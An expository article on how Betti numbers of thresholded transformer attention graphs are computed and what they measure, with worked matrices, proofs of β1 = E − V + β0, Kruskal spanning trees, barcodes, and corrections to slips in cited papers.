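# What the Betti Numbers of Thresholded Attention Graphs Measure

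## From an attention matrix to a graph and its Betti numbers

Betti numbers count the pieces and holes of a shape. The first, β0, is the number of separate pieces, β1 the number of independent loops, and β2 the number of enclosed voids. Henri Poincaré named them after the Italian mathematician Enrico Betti, and for most of their history they were a topic in pure mathematics. They have been applied to language models through attention, the mechanism that carries information between words in a transformer (the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models). Attention produces a table of numbers, one for each pair of words. Joining two words whenever their number is large enough produces a graph whose pieces and loops can be counted.

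Researchers mostly feed these counts to a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into classes. *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues, 2021) used them to tell machine-written text from human writing. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2022) used them to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) followed the loops from layer to layer to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported.

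### The attention matrix

A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. A head updates the internal representation of each token (a list of numbers) by mixing in information from other tokens. The attention weights are the proportions of that mix. BERT-base, the Google model used in much of this work, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 tables of weights for a single sentence.

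To get the weights, a head computes two lists of numbers for every token, a query and a key. The score s_ij for a pair of tokens i and j is the product of i's query with j's key (multiply entry by entry, then add up), divided by √d, where d is the length of the lists. A function named softmax then turns each row of scores into weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_in))

For example, softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The attention matrix is the full table of weights a_ij. Row i holds the weights that token i assigns, and token i is said to "attend to" token j with weight a_ij. Every row sums to 1 because softmax divides by the row's total. Columns need not sum to 1, so one token can receive a large weight from every other token.

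BERT's attention is bidirectional, meaning each token can attend to tokens both before and after it. GPT-style models, which generate text one token at a time, use causal attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A mask removes the later tokens before the softmax is applied, so all entries above the diagonal of the attention matrix are zero. The first token can attend only to itself, with weight exactly 1.

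### From the matrix to a graph

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and a set of edges that each join two vertices. Here the vertices are the tokens, including the markers that BERT adds at the beginning and end of its input. The three words "I love you" therefore make a graph with five vertices.

Softmax never returns an exact zero, so joining two tokens whenever there is any attention between them would join every pair. This is true even of causal attention, because the later of any two tokens always gives the earlier one some weight. Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya (2022), in *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need*, start from this complete graph, with an arrow for every entry of the matrix, including an arrow from each token to itself. They fix a threshold t between 0 and 1 and delete every arrow with a weight below t. They then discard the remaining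 weights and the directions, so two tokens share an edge if at least one of them attends to the other with weight t or more.

An invented matrix for five tokens shows the steps. Each row gives the weights that one token assigns.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| **B** | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **C** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
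| **D** | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| **E** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

At t = 0.3, eight entries remain. A and B attend to each other, and because the graph is undirected, those two entries make one edge. The largest entry in the matrix, the 0.70 that E assigns to itself, makes no edge because an edge needs two different vertices. The graph therefore has six edges: AB, BC, CD, DA, CE and DE. They form a square ABCD and a triangle CDE that share the side CD.

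Dropping self-attention matters because graph software often accepts an edge from a vertex to itself and counts it as a loop, which would give the matrix above one loop too many. Texts on the subject rule this out by requiring a simple graph, which *Persistent homology of unweighted complex networks via discrete Morse theory* (2019) describes as having no self-loops and no repeated edges.

Symmetrizing the attention matrix, which removes the directions, also involves a choice. Drawing an edge when the weight in at least one direction reaches t is equivalent to replacing the two weights between a pair of tokens with the larger one, and Cherniavskii and colleagues explicitly use this maximum. *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability* (AlMarri, 2026) uses the average of the two weights instead. In the example, at t = 0.3, the maximum gives six edges, but the average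 gives only two, AB and BC. In a causal model one of the two weights is always zero, so the average is half the maximum, and a threshold of 0.1 on averages gives the same graph as 0.2 on maxima. *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that write program code, avoids the choice by using the one nonzero weight.

Studies also differ in how many graphs they build per text. Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya build one for each head at each of six thresholds and record β0 and β1 for each graph, giving 1,728 numbers for 144 heads. Samaga and colleagues first average all the heads of a layer into one matrix, and in their main experiments they keep the top 10 percent of weights, regardless of their size. Sekuloski, Kitanovski and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies in *Exploring the Potential of Topological Data Analysis for Explainable Large Language Models*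 and found that papers that combine heads and layers often don't specify exactly how. The Betti number of an attention graph is therefore undefined until one specifies the head (or the averaging), the symmetrization and the threshold.

### Components, loops and voids

A component is a maximal set of vertices connected by paths of edges, and β0 is the number of components. Counting loops and voids requires homology, which defines when a loop goes around a hole and when two loops count as different.

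A simplex is a vertex (dimension 0), an edge (dimension 1), a filled triangle (dimension 2), a solid tetrahedron (dimension 3), and so on. Here the vertices are tokens, so a simplex of dimension p is a set of p + 1 tokens. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that contains every face of each of its members, so a complex with a filled triangle also has the triangle's three edges and three vertices. A graph is a simplicial complex that contains only vertices and edges.

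A chain is any selection of simplices of the same dimension, such as a set of edges. When chains are added, a simplex that appears twice cancels out. The boundary of an edge is its two endpoints, the boundary of a filled triangle is its three edges, and the boundary of a chain is the sum of the boundaries of its members. In the example, the path AB + BC has boundary A + C, because B appears twice and cancels. A chain with no boundary is called a cycle. The closed circuit AB + BC + CD + DA is a cycle because every vertex appears twice in the sum of its edges' boundaries.

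Not every cycle surrounds a hole. The three edges of a filled triangle form a cycle, but there is solid material inside it. Homology therefore treats a cycle as nothing if it is the boundary of a chain one dimension up, and it treats two cycles as the same if their sum is such a boundary. What remains is a vector space for each dimension p:

H_p = (cycles of dimension p) / (boundaries of chains of dimension p + 1)

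The Betti number βp is the dimension of H_p. *Cliques and Cavities in the Human Connectome* (2016), a study of brain networks, explains this algebra step by step with pictures. The formula in the appendix of Kushnareva and colleagues has all chains where it should have cycles. This must be a mistake, because it would make β1 of a graph equal to the number of edges, and the same appendix later gives the correct count, which is edges minus vertices plus components. Their definition also uses integer coefficients, while the cancelling rule above uses arithmetic modulo 2, but for graphs both give the same Betti numbers.

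A picture for each of the three:

- **β0.** Three islands with no bridge between them have β0 = 3, however many roads there are on each island.
- **β1.** A figure of eight bent out of wire has β1 = 2. Its whole outline is also a closed circuit, but that circuit is the sum of the two smaller ones, so it adds nothing to the count. This is what "independent" means in "independent loops".
- **β2.** A hollow eight-sided die, made of eight triangular panels with air inside, has β2 = 1. It has β1 = 0, because any loop drawn on its surface is the rim of some set of panels.

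### Lowering the threshold

Any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and Kushnareva and colleagues acknowledge that changing it changes the edges, components and loops. They therefore consider all the thresholds together, a method from topological data analysis, the branch of statistics that applies topology to data. As t is lowered gradually from a value so high that no edge qualifies, edges are added and never removed. This growing sequence of graphs is called a filtration.

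The five tokens in the matrix above start as separate components. Edge AB enters at 0.60, BC at 0.55 and CD at 0.45, each merging two components. At 0.40, edge DA closes the square, creating a loop. Edge CE connects the last isolated token at 0.35, and DE closes the triangle at 0.30.

A barcode records this history as a list of intervals, one for each feature, from the threshold where the feature appears to the threshold where it disappears. The example has five bars for components. All five begin together because every token is present from the start. Four end, at 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35, and the fifth never ends. Most software takes as input a quantity that increases as attention decreases, so papers usually replace each weight w by 1 − w. The four bars then run from 0 to 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65.

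The original papers also describe the process in reverse, removing edges as the threshold rises. Kushnareva and colleagues illustrate this with one head of BERT reading "I love you". With weights under 0.2 left out, the graph has six edges, one component and two loops. A higher threshold breaks both loops and splits the graph into two components, and once no edges remain there are five. In this description, components are "born" as edges are removed. The computation instead uses 1 − w and adds edges, so components can only merge.

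### Bare graph or clique complex

So far we have treated the triangle C–D–E as just three edges. The matrix doesn't determine whether it should count as a loop, since it contains weights for pairs of tokens but not for triples. There are two standard ways to make that choice.

Betti numbers can be computed from the bare graph, which has only vertices and edges, or from its clique complex. In the bare graph, every closed circuit surrounds a hole because nothing fills it. A clique is a set of vertices in which every two are joined, and the clique complex fills in every clique. Three mutually joined vertices become a solid triangle, four become a solid tetrahedron, and so on. Papers that start from distances call the same construction a Vietoris–Rips complex. At t = 0.3, the example has β1 = 2 as a bare graph, for the square and the triangle. As a clique complex it has β1 = 1, because the triangle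 is filled, leaving only the square open.

The two readings always agree on β0, because a triangle's corners are already connected before it is filled. They can differ on β1, as in the example, and on β2. A bare graph has no surfaces, so its β2 is always 0, while the filled triangles of a clique complex can form a closed shell like the hollow die.

Each reading has good precedent. *Topological strata of weighted complex networks* (2013) thresholds a weighted network and builds the clique complex at every step. Heo, Choi and Jung (2025), in *Persistent Homology with Path-Representable Distances on Graph Data*, give a reason for this kind of enrichment, which is that a filtration on the bare graph can do little except add edges. The bare graph is also a legitimate object, and Samaga and colleagues compute their loops on it.

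Confusingly, both readings use the same symbols, sometimes in the same paper. Kushnareva and colleagues compute β0 and β1 at each threshold from the bare graph, but they compute their barcodes with Ripser++, which works on the clique complex. Cherniavskii and colleagues adopt the same two sets of features. In both studies, a classifier can therefore receive a loop count that treats the triangle C–D–E as a hole and a barcode that treats it as filled.

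## Counting loops: edges minus vertices plus components

On the bare graph, one can count the loops without finding any of them. Let E be the number of edges, V the number of vertices (the tokens) and β0 the number of components. Then

β1 = E − V + β0

Kushnareva and colleagues state this formula, as do Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya. Cherniavskii and colleagues use it when they discuss computing time. Finding β0 takes time proportional to the number of edges plus the number of tokens. Computing β1 then takes constant time, because it requires only a subtraction and an addition.

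For the input "I love you", the BERT head's graph has five vertices, six edges and one component. The formula gives 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 loops, which matches the number that Kushnareva and colleagues report. The formula can also give the number of edges. At the higher threshold, their graph has two components and no loops, so it must have exactly three edges left.

Gustav Kirchhoff introduced this number as the cyclomatic number, before the name "Betti number" existed. Graph theorists also call it the circuit rank. It equals the smallest number of edges one has to delete to remove every loop from the graph.

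### A six-token example

Take the sentence "the cat sat down", with BERT's start marker (CLS) and end marker (SEP) around it. Suppose one head produces these weights, which are invented:

| | CLS | the | cat | sat | down | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CLS** | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| **the** | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| **cat** | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
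| **sat** | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| **down** | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| **SEP** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Six tokens form 15 pairs. Symmetrizing by the maximum assigns a weight of 0.30 to the pair CLS–the and 0.25 to CLS–SEP. Lowering the threshold produces the following graphs.

| t | Edges added since the row above | E | β0 | β1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
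| 0.55 | down–SEP | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.40 | sat–down, the–cat, cat–sat | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | CLS–the, CLS–SEP | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | CLS–cat | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.08 | CLS–sat, sat–SEP | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.05 | CLS–down, the–sat, cat–down, cat–SEP | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.03 | the–down, the–SEP | 15 | 1 | 10 |

At 0.40 the four words and SEP form a chain, and CLS is still on its own. At 0.25 the graph is a ring through all six tokens in sentence order, closed by the edge CLS–SEP. The edge CLS–cat then cuts across the ring, which gives two independent loops.

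### Proof by adding edges one at a time

With no edges, every token is its own component, so β0 = V. There are no loops, and E − V + β0 = 0 − V + V = 0, so the formula holds. We then add the edges one at a time, in any order. Each new edge, between tokens u and v, falls into one of two cases.

Suppose first that u and v lie in different components. The new edge merges the two components, so E rises by one, β0 falls by one, and E − V + β0 stays the same. The new edge belongs to no cycle, so β1 also stays the same. If it did belong to a cycle, the rest of that cycle would be a set of old edges whose boundary is u + v. But every old edge has both ends in the same component, so the boundary of any set of old edges contains an even number of vertices from each component. Since u would be the only boundary vertex in its component, no such cycle exists.

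Now suppose u and v already lie in the same component. E rises by one and β0 doesn't change, so the right-hand side of the formula rises by one. Some path of old edges connects u to v, and together with the new edge it forms a cycle. This cycle isn't a combination of old cycles, because none of them contains the new edge, so β1 rises by at least one. It can't rise by more, because adding any two cycles that use the new edge cancels that edge and leaves an old cycle.

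So each edge either merges two components or closes one loop. In the example, the five heaviest edges each merge two components, forming a spanning tree that connects the whole sentence without a loop. The other ten edges each close a loop, which gives the 10 in the last row.

Delfinado and Edelsbrunner (1993), in *An Incremental Algorithm for Betti Numbers of Simplicial Complexes*, turned this kind of argument into a general procedure. They add simplices one at a time, and each simplex of dimension k either raises βk by one or lowers the Betti number one dimension below by one. They track the components with union-find, a data structure that gives each component a label. When an edge arrives, the program looks up the labels of its two ends. If they match, the edge closes a loop. Otherwise, the program merges the two components. Adding the edges from heaviest to lightest gives β0 and β1 at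 every threshold, and the running time is very nearly proportional to the number of simplices.

The same argument gives the largest possible loop count. No edge ever lowers β1 on the bare graph, so the count is largest when every pair of tokens shares an edge. With n tokens there are then n(n − 1)/2 edges and one component, which gives

maximum β1 = n(n − 1)/2 − n + 1 = (n − 1)(n − 2)/2

The maximum number of loops is 10 for six tokens and 8,001 for 128 tokens, the length at which Kushnareva and colleagues cut off their texts. This maximum grows roughly with the square of the length, so a raw loop count means little without the number of tokens. A count of 100 is about a quarter of the maximum for 30 tokens but just over 1 percent of the maximum for 128.

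### Proof by the rank of the boundary map

The formula also follows from linear algebra, directly from the definition of homology. The boundary map takes a set of edges to the vertices where an odd number of those edges end. One can write it as a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each edge, putting a 1 where the token is an end of the edge. At t = 0.20 the example gives:

| | CLS–the | the–cat | cat–sat | sat–down | down–SEP | CLS–SEP | CLS–cat |
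|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CLS** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **the** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **cat** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **sat** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **down** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **SEP** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A cycle is a set of columns that add up to zero in arithmetic modulo 2. The bare graph has no filled triangles for a cycle to bound, so β1 is the dimension of the space of cycles. By the rank–nullity theorem, the number of columns, E, equals the rank of the matrix plus this dimension, so β1 = E − rank. It remains to show that the rank is V − β0.

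The rank is the dimension of the space of boundaries, the vertex sets that the map can produce. These are exactly the sets with an even number of vertices in each component. Every boundary has this property because each edge has both ends in one component. Conversely, if a set has this property, we can pair up its vertices within each component and connect each pair by a path. The sum of these paths has the set as its boundary. In a component with m vertices, we can choose freely whether to include each of the first m − 1, and the even-number rule then decides the last. Each component therefore contributes m − 1 dimensions, for a total of V − β0.

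In the table, the rank is 6 − 1 = 5, which leaves 7 − 5 = 2 independent cycles. One possible pair is the triangle CLS–the–cat and the ring through all six tokens. Adding them cancels the edges CLS–the and the–cat and leaves the five-sided loop CLS–cat–sat–down–SEP, so that loop isn't counted as a third.

*Cycles and cuts in graphs*, a set of lecture notes from Reed College, proves the same result with integer coefficients, where each edge has a direction and its boundary is its head minus its tail. The notes also construct a full set of independent loops. The construction starts with edges that connect each component without closing a loop. Each remaining edge closes exactly one loop with these edges, and the resulting loops form a basis for all the loops in the graph.

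### Independent loops and simple cycles

*Can BERT eat RuCoLA?* (2023), which applies the method of Kushnareva and colleagues to Russian sentences, describes the first two Betti numbers as the number of connected components and "the number of simple cycles". The description of β1 is wrong in general, because a graph usually has more simple cycles (closed circuits that visit no vertex twice) than independent loops. At t = 0.20 the example has three simple cycles (the triangle, the five-sided loop and the ring), but β1 is 2. With all 15 edges present it has 197 (20 triangles, 45 four-sided loops, 72 five-sided loops and 60 six-sided loops), but β1 is only 10. The two counts agree only when no two simple cycles share an edge.

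This may be loose wording, since a program that follows the original method would return β1, but the difference matters to anyone trying to reproduce a number. Kushnareva et al. and Cherniavskii et al. also count simple cycles, as a separate feature of the directed graph. No similar formula exists for that feature. Cherniavskii et al. note that counting simple cycles takes exponential time in the worst case, and they stop the search once they have found a preset number. Their cycle feature can therefore be lower than the true count, while β1 is always exact.

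### Conventions that change the answer

The formula is simple, so almost any error in using it will come from what is counted in E. The Reed notes prove it for graphs in which an edge may join a vertex to itself and several edges may join the same two vertices. Self-loops and doubled edges both count as cycles there, so a program that includes them will still satisfy the formula but will count the loops of a different graph.

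Self-attention is the more obvious case. Each token whose weight on itself is at least t adds one false loop. In the example, SEP's weight on itself is 0.70, so there is a false loop even at t = 0.55, where the graph has a single edge. Once t is low enough, every token adds one. In a causal model, the first token's weight on itself is always 1, so there is at least one false loop at every threshold.

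Reciprocated pairs are easier to miss. These are pairs in which both tokens attend to each other with weight t or more. In the undirected graph such a pair has one edge, but in the directed graph it has two arrows. If E is the number of arrows, the formula adds one false loop for each reciprocated pair. The effect on the example looks like this:

| t | Reciprocated pairs | Tokens with self-attention of t or more | Correct β1 | β1 if E counts arrows between different tokens | β1 if E counts undirected edges plus self-attention |
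|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.08 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 15 | 14 |
| 0.03 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 22 | 16 |

At t = 0.08, either mistake adds six false loops to the four real ones. At 0.05 and 0.03, the values in both wrong columns exceed 10, the maximum number of loops for six tokens, which is one way to notice the mistake.

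Arrows and edges do appear side by side in the literature. Kushnareva and colleagues take the number of edges from the directed graph and the Betti numbers from the undirected one. Their definition of the directed graph doesn't exclude self-attention either. With their edge count written as e, the relation between the features is

β1 = e − (reciprocated pairs) − (self-attention entries) − V + β0

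For BERT, the directed edge count e, the vertex count V and β0 do not determine β1. Suppose there are three tokens and no self-attention. If A attends to B, B to C and C to A, the graph has three arrows, one component and one loop. If A and B attend to each other and B attends to C, it still has three arrows and one component, but no loop. β1 therefore adds some information to the directed edge count, namely how much of the attention is mutual or goes from a token to itself.

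In a causal model, that extra information mostly disappears. Two different tokens can't attend to each other, because only the later one can attend to the earlier one, so the number of arrows between different tokens equals the number of undirected edges. β1 therefore equals e − V + β0 exactly, provided that e excludes the diagonal. The same is true of BERT when E is counted on the undirected graph.

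A loop in the undirected graph also need not be a circuit along the arrows. In the example at t = 0.25, the ring consists of two routes from CLS to SEP, one through the words and one direct. SEP attends only to itself at this threshold, so no arrow leads back. Apart from self-attention, the only circuit along the arrows is CLS and "the" attending to each other, which is a single edge with no loop in the undirected graph. A causal graph has no circuits of arrows between different tokens, however large its β1.

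Another mistake is to leave out tokens that have no edges, such as CLS at t = 0.40, which can happen when a program builds its graph from a list of edges. V and β0 are then too small by the same amount, so the errors cancel in β1, but the reported β0 is wrong.

### Different graphs with the same counts

Rearranging the terms gives V − E = β0 − β1. Both sides equal the Euler characteristic of the graph. Smith and Zavala (2021), in *The Euler Characteristic*, recommend it as a simple summary of complex data. They warn that a single value can't distinguish graphs with different shapes if the ratio of vertices to edges is the same. (For graphs of different sizes, the difference V − E has to match instead.) To address this, they suggest using the weights to plot the Euler characteristic over a range of thresholds.

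For a bare attention graph, the curve of β0 − β1 against the threshold t doesn't depend on how the edges are arranged. V is fixed, so the curve is the number of tokens minus the number of pairs whose weight has reached t, and shuffling the weights among the pairs wouldn't change it. Anything the Betti numbers reveal about the arrangement is in how the difference splits into β0 and β1, and once the difference is known, either number gives the other. For example, six edges on six tokens always give a difference of 0, but they can form a ring, with one component and one loop, or join every pair among four tokens and leave the other two alone, with three components and three loops.

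This matters for studies that fix the number of edges in advance. Samaga and colleagues keep a fixed percentage of the weights in each layer, so longer texts get more edges. Suppose they keep the top 10 percent in a causal model, counting one weight for each pair of different tokens. A text of 100 tokens then has 495 edges and a text of 200 tokens has 1,990. If each graph is connected, they have 396 and 1,791 loops respectively, regardless of content. With the numbers of tokens and edges fixed, only the number of components can change the total, and each additional component adds one loop. Their method also tracks which loops survive from one layer to the next, which the formula doesn't determine.

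V, E and β0 don't determine how long a loop is, because a loop of any length counts as one. The ring at t = 0.25 has six vertices, six edges, one component and one loop. So does a graph on the same tokens in which CLS, "the" and "cat" form a triangle and "sat", "down" and SEP extend from "cat" in a chain. The loop in the ring passes through all six tokens, while the loop in the other graph passes through only three neighbouring ones.

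Using more thresholds doesn't necessarily distinguish the two graphs. Exchanging the weights of two pairs, so that CLS–cat has 0.25 and CLS–SEP has 0.22, gives the second graph from the example. Small changes to the self-attention weights keep every row of the matrix summing to 1. The same five edges connect the tokens, and both exchanged edges only close loops, so E, β0 and β1 are the same for both matrices at every threshold from 1 down to 0. The clique complex does distinguish them at t = 0.25, because it fills in the triangle and leaves the ring open.

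## What the component count measures

The five heaviest edges of the six-token example form its maximum spanning tree, the heaviest set of edges that connects all the tokens without closing a loop. The weights of these edges determine β0 completely. For a text of n tokens,

β0 at threshold t = n − (number of tree edges with weight t or more)

### Building the tree with Kruskal's algorithm

The mathematician Joseph Kruskal published a simple way to find this tree in 1956. Go through the edges from heaviest to lightest. Keep an edge if its two ends lie in different components, and skip it otherwise. In the example, the algorithm keeps these edges:

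| Edge kept | Weight w | Components left | 1 − w |
|---|---|---|---|
| down–SEP | 0.60 | 5 | 0.40 |
| sat–down | 0.50 | 4 | 0.50 |
| the–cat | 0.45 | 3 | 0.55 |
| cat–sat | 0.45 | 2 | 0.55 |
| CLS–the | 0.30 | 1 | 0.70 |
| **Total** | 2.30 | | 2.70 |

CLS–SEP comes next, at 0.25, but all the tokens are already in one component, so the algorithm skips it and the nine edges after it.

The formula for β0 follows from an observation in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), a paper comparing the internal representations of different models. At every stage, the edges kept so far have the same components as the thresholded graph, because each skipped edge lies inside an existing component. Each kept edge lowers the number of components by one, so β0 is n minus the number of edges kept.

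No other spanning tree is heavier than Kruskal's. In any other spanning tree, the edges of weight t or more all belong to the thresholded graph and form no loop, so there are at most n − β0 of them. Kruskal's tree has exactly that many. This is true at every t, so for every k, the kth heaviest edge of Kruskal's tree weighs at least as much as the kth heaviest edge of the other tree. The total weight of Kruskal's tree is therefore at least as large, and the totals are equal only if both trees have the same list of edge weights.

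Tied weights can therefore change which edges are in the tree, but not its list of weights. *TopoSteer* (2026) also notes this for distances between points. If CLS–SEP had also weighed 0.30, the algorithm could have kept it instead of CLS–the, and the weights would still have been 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.30.

As the threshold falls, β0 drops at each tree weight. In the example, it is 6 above 0.60, 5 from 0.60, 4 from 0.50, 2 from 0.45 (where two tree edges have the same weight), and 1 from 0.30 down. The curve contains the same information as the sorted list of n − 1 tree weights. For a text of 128 tokens, it gives the weights of only 127 of the 8,128 pairs.

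The other weights matter only because they are too light to enter the tree. Two tokens are in the same component at threshold t if some path between them uses only edges of weight t or more. The highest threshold at which they are connected is therefore set by the best path, the one whose weakest edge is heaviest. CLS and SEP have a direct edge of 0.25, but they are already in the same component at 0.30, through the four words. Raising the direct edge to 0.29 would not change β0 at any threshold. A single edge at or above the threshold also merges two connected groups of fifty tokens into one component, just as a thousand such edges would.

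### The remaining edges are the loops

Kruskal's algorithm skips exactly the edges that close loops. Each edge of the bare graph therefore contributes to one of two barcodes. A tree edge ends a component bar, and any other edge starts a loop bar, which never ends because nothing fills a loop in a bare graph. In the example, five component bars end at 1 − w = 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.70, and ten loop bars start at 0.75, 0.78, 0.92 (twice), 0.95 (four times) and 0.97 (twice).

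*Fast Topological Clustering with Wasserstein Distance* (2021) contains the same result for a rising threshold instead of a falling one. As the threshold rises, each deleted edge either splits a component or breaks a loop, so its weight is either the birth value of a component or the death value of a loop. *Topologically Invariant Permutation Test* (2025) describes the lists of births and deaths as sharing no values, which requires that no tree edge has the same weight as a loop edge.

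So the two barcodes amount to the sorted list of all edge weights, with n − 1 of them marked as belonging to the tree. Only the marks depend on which tokens the weights connect. The kth tree edge must fall between places k and k(k − 1)/2 + 1 in the list. It can't come later because every edge before it joins two tokens that the first k − 1 tree edges connect, and those tree edges connect at most k tokens in one group, which has k(k − 1)/2 pairs.

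In the six-token example, the five tree edges have the five largest weights, so β0 falls as fast as those 15 weights allow. If the ten largest weights had all connected pairs among the same five tokens, the sixth token would have joined at 0.05 instead of 0.30. The five-token matrix with the square ABCD falls between these two cases. Its tree edges rank 1, 2, 3 and 5 by weight, because DA closes the square at 0.40 before CE attaches the last token at 0.35.

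### Recovering the barcode from Betti numbers

In general, Betti numbers contain less information than a barcode. For example, bars from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4 give the same count at every level as bars from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 3. This ambiguity can't arise on a bare graph, because all component bars start together and no loop bar ends. Every drop in β0 is then the end of a component bar, and every rise in β1 is the start of a loop bar. Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya give this as their reason for using Betti numbers alone.

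The argument recovers the exact barcode only if we know the Betti numbers at every edge weight, and they used six thresholds. Six values of β0 give a coarse histogram of the tree weights. We can work out how many weights lie between one threshold and the next, but not what those weights are. In the example, β0 is 5 at 0.55, 2 at 0.40 and 1 at 0.25, so three tree weights lie from 0.40 up to 0.55 and one lies from 0.25 up to 0.40.

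Kushnareva and colleagues also claim the converse, that the component barcode gives all the Betti numbers at every threshold, but this is right only for β0. Finding β1 also requires the number of edges at each threshold, because the component barcode does not record when the loop edges arrive.

Both papers contain a slip in the appendix where they make this argument. They equate β0 at level l with the number of component bars "of length at most l". Here l is measured on the 1 − w scale, so the graph at level l contains every edge with 1 − w of l or less. A bar of length at most l has already ended by that level, so its component has merged into another. The correct statement is:

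β0 at level l = number of component bars longer than l, including the infinite one

In the example, at l = 0.55 (threshold t = 0.45), the printed rule gives 4 because four bars have length 0.55 or less. Two bars are longer, one of length 0.70 and one infinite, so the correct β0 is 2. At l = 0 no bar has ended, so the printed rule gives 0 components when there are six. In general, the printed rule gives n − β0, which is the number of merges. The slip doesn't affect the β0 features in either paper, because both compute β0 directly from the thresholded graph. Both appendices describe loops correctly.

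### The sum of the bars

Many papers summarise the component barcode by the total length of its finite bars. Cherniavskii and colleagues call this total H0S and the average length H0M. Each finite bar has length 1 − w for one tree edge, so if M is the total weight of the maximum spanning tree,

H0S = (n − 1) − M

H0M = 1 − M/(n − 1)

For the example, these are 5 − 2.30 = 2.70 and 1 − 0.46 = 0.54. Cherniavskii and colleagues use a four-vertex graph with bars of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which has an H0S of 1.2 and an H0M of 0.4.

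H0S is also the area between the β0 curve and the horizontal line at height 1, as t runs from 0 to 1. A tree edge of weight w adds one to β0 at every threshold above w, so it contributes 1 − w to the area. Summing bar lengths therefore avoids choosing a threshold, but it still summarizes the same β0 curve.

Kushnareva and colleagues cut their texts at 128 tokens, and in their appendix they give the sum as 128 − M. A tree on 128 tokens has 127 edges, so the finite bars add up to 127 − M. The total is 128 − M only if it includes the infinite bar, cut off at 1 where the weights reach zero, which gives the whole area under the β0 curve. But in the caption of their worked example, they say that they ignore the infinite bar. For texts of the same length this makes no practical difference, because adding 1 to every value of a feature doesn't help or hurt a classifier. More seriously, the constant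 is right only for texts that fill all 128 places. A text of 40 tokens has a sum of 39 − M, so if a dataset contains short texts, the sum varies with length as well as with attention.

The choice of symmetrization also changes the sum. If the example uses the average instead of the maximum, the tree keeps the same five edges, but their weights fall to 0.35, 0.31, 0.275, 0.275 and 0.265, and H0S rises from 2.70 to 3.525. In a causal model, averaging halves every weight, so the tree stays the same and each bar grows from 1 − w to 1 − w/2.

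Kushnareva and colleagues found that in some heads of BERT the sum tends to be lower for human text than for text generated by GPT-2. They interpret this to mean that attention on human text concentrates on the tree ("the skeleton"), while attention on generated text spreads more evenly over all the edges. At equal length, a lower sum does mean a heavier tree. But a light tree doesn't necessarily mean evenly spread attention, because the weight can also go to the diagonal. If every token attends almost entirely to itself, attention is about as concentrated as it can be, yet the tree weighs almost nothing and the sum is close to its maximum.

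### The number of bars is the number of tokens

β0 at a threshold is easy to confuse with the number of component bars, but the second number has nothing to do with attention. Every token starts one bar, so there are n bars, of which n − 1 are finite. *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) gives the general form for any graph that ends up connected: one infinite bar and a finite bar for every other vertex, all starting at 0. Filling in cliques doesn't change this. Stopping the filtration early does. If a program stops at t = 0.40 in the example, CLS is still separate, and there are two infinite bars and four finite ones.

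Kushnareva and colleagues include the "overall number of bars" among their features, but for connected components this number measures only the length of the text in tokens. When a reported β0 never changes, as in the results for the Pythia language models, one possible explanation is that it counts all the bars rather than the components at a given threshold. Length can also matter to the classifier. Cherniavskii and colleagues reduced their features to principal components, which are weighted combinations of correlated features, and one of the six most important consists of features equal to the number of tokens.

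Even without the number of bars, length is easy to recover. AlMarri describes each head by ten summaries of its finite bars, including their sum S and their mean. The mean is S/(n − 1) by definition, so dividing S by the mean gives n − 1, and

n = 1 + S / mean

In the example, 2.70 / 0.54 = 5, so n = 6. The identity holds for any attention matrix whose bars have a nonzero sum, and for either symmetrization. It therefore applies to any feature set that includes both the sum and the mean, such as the one used by Kushnareva and colleagues.

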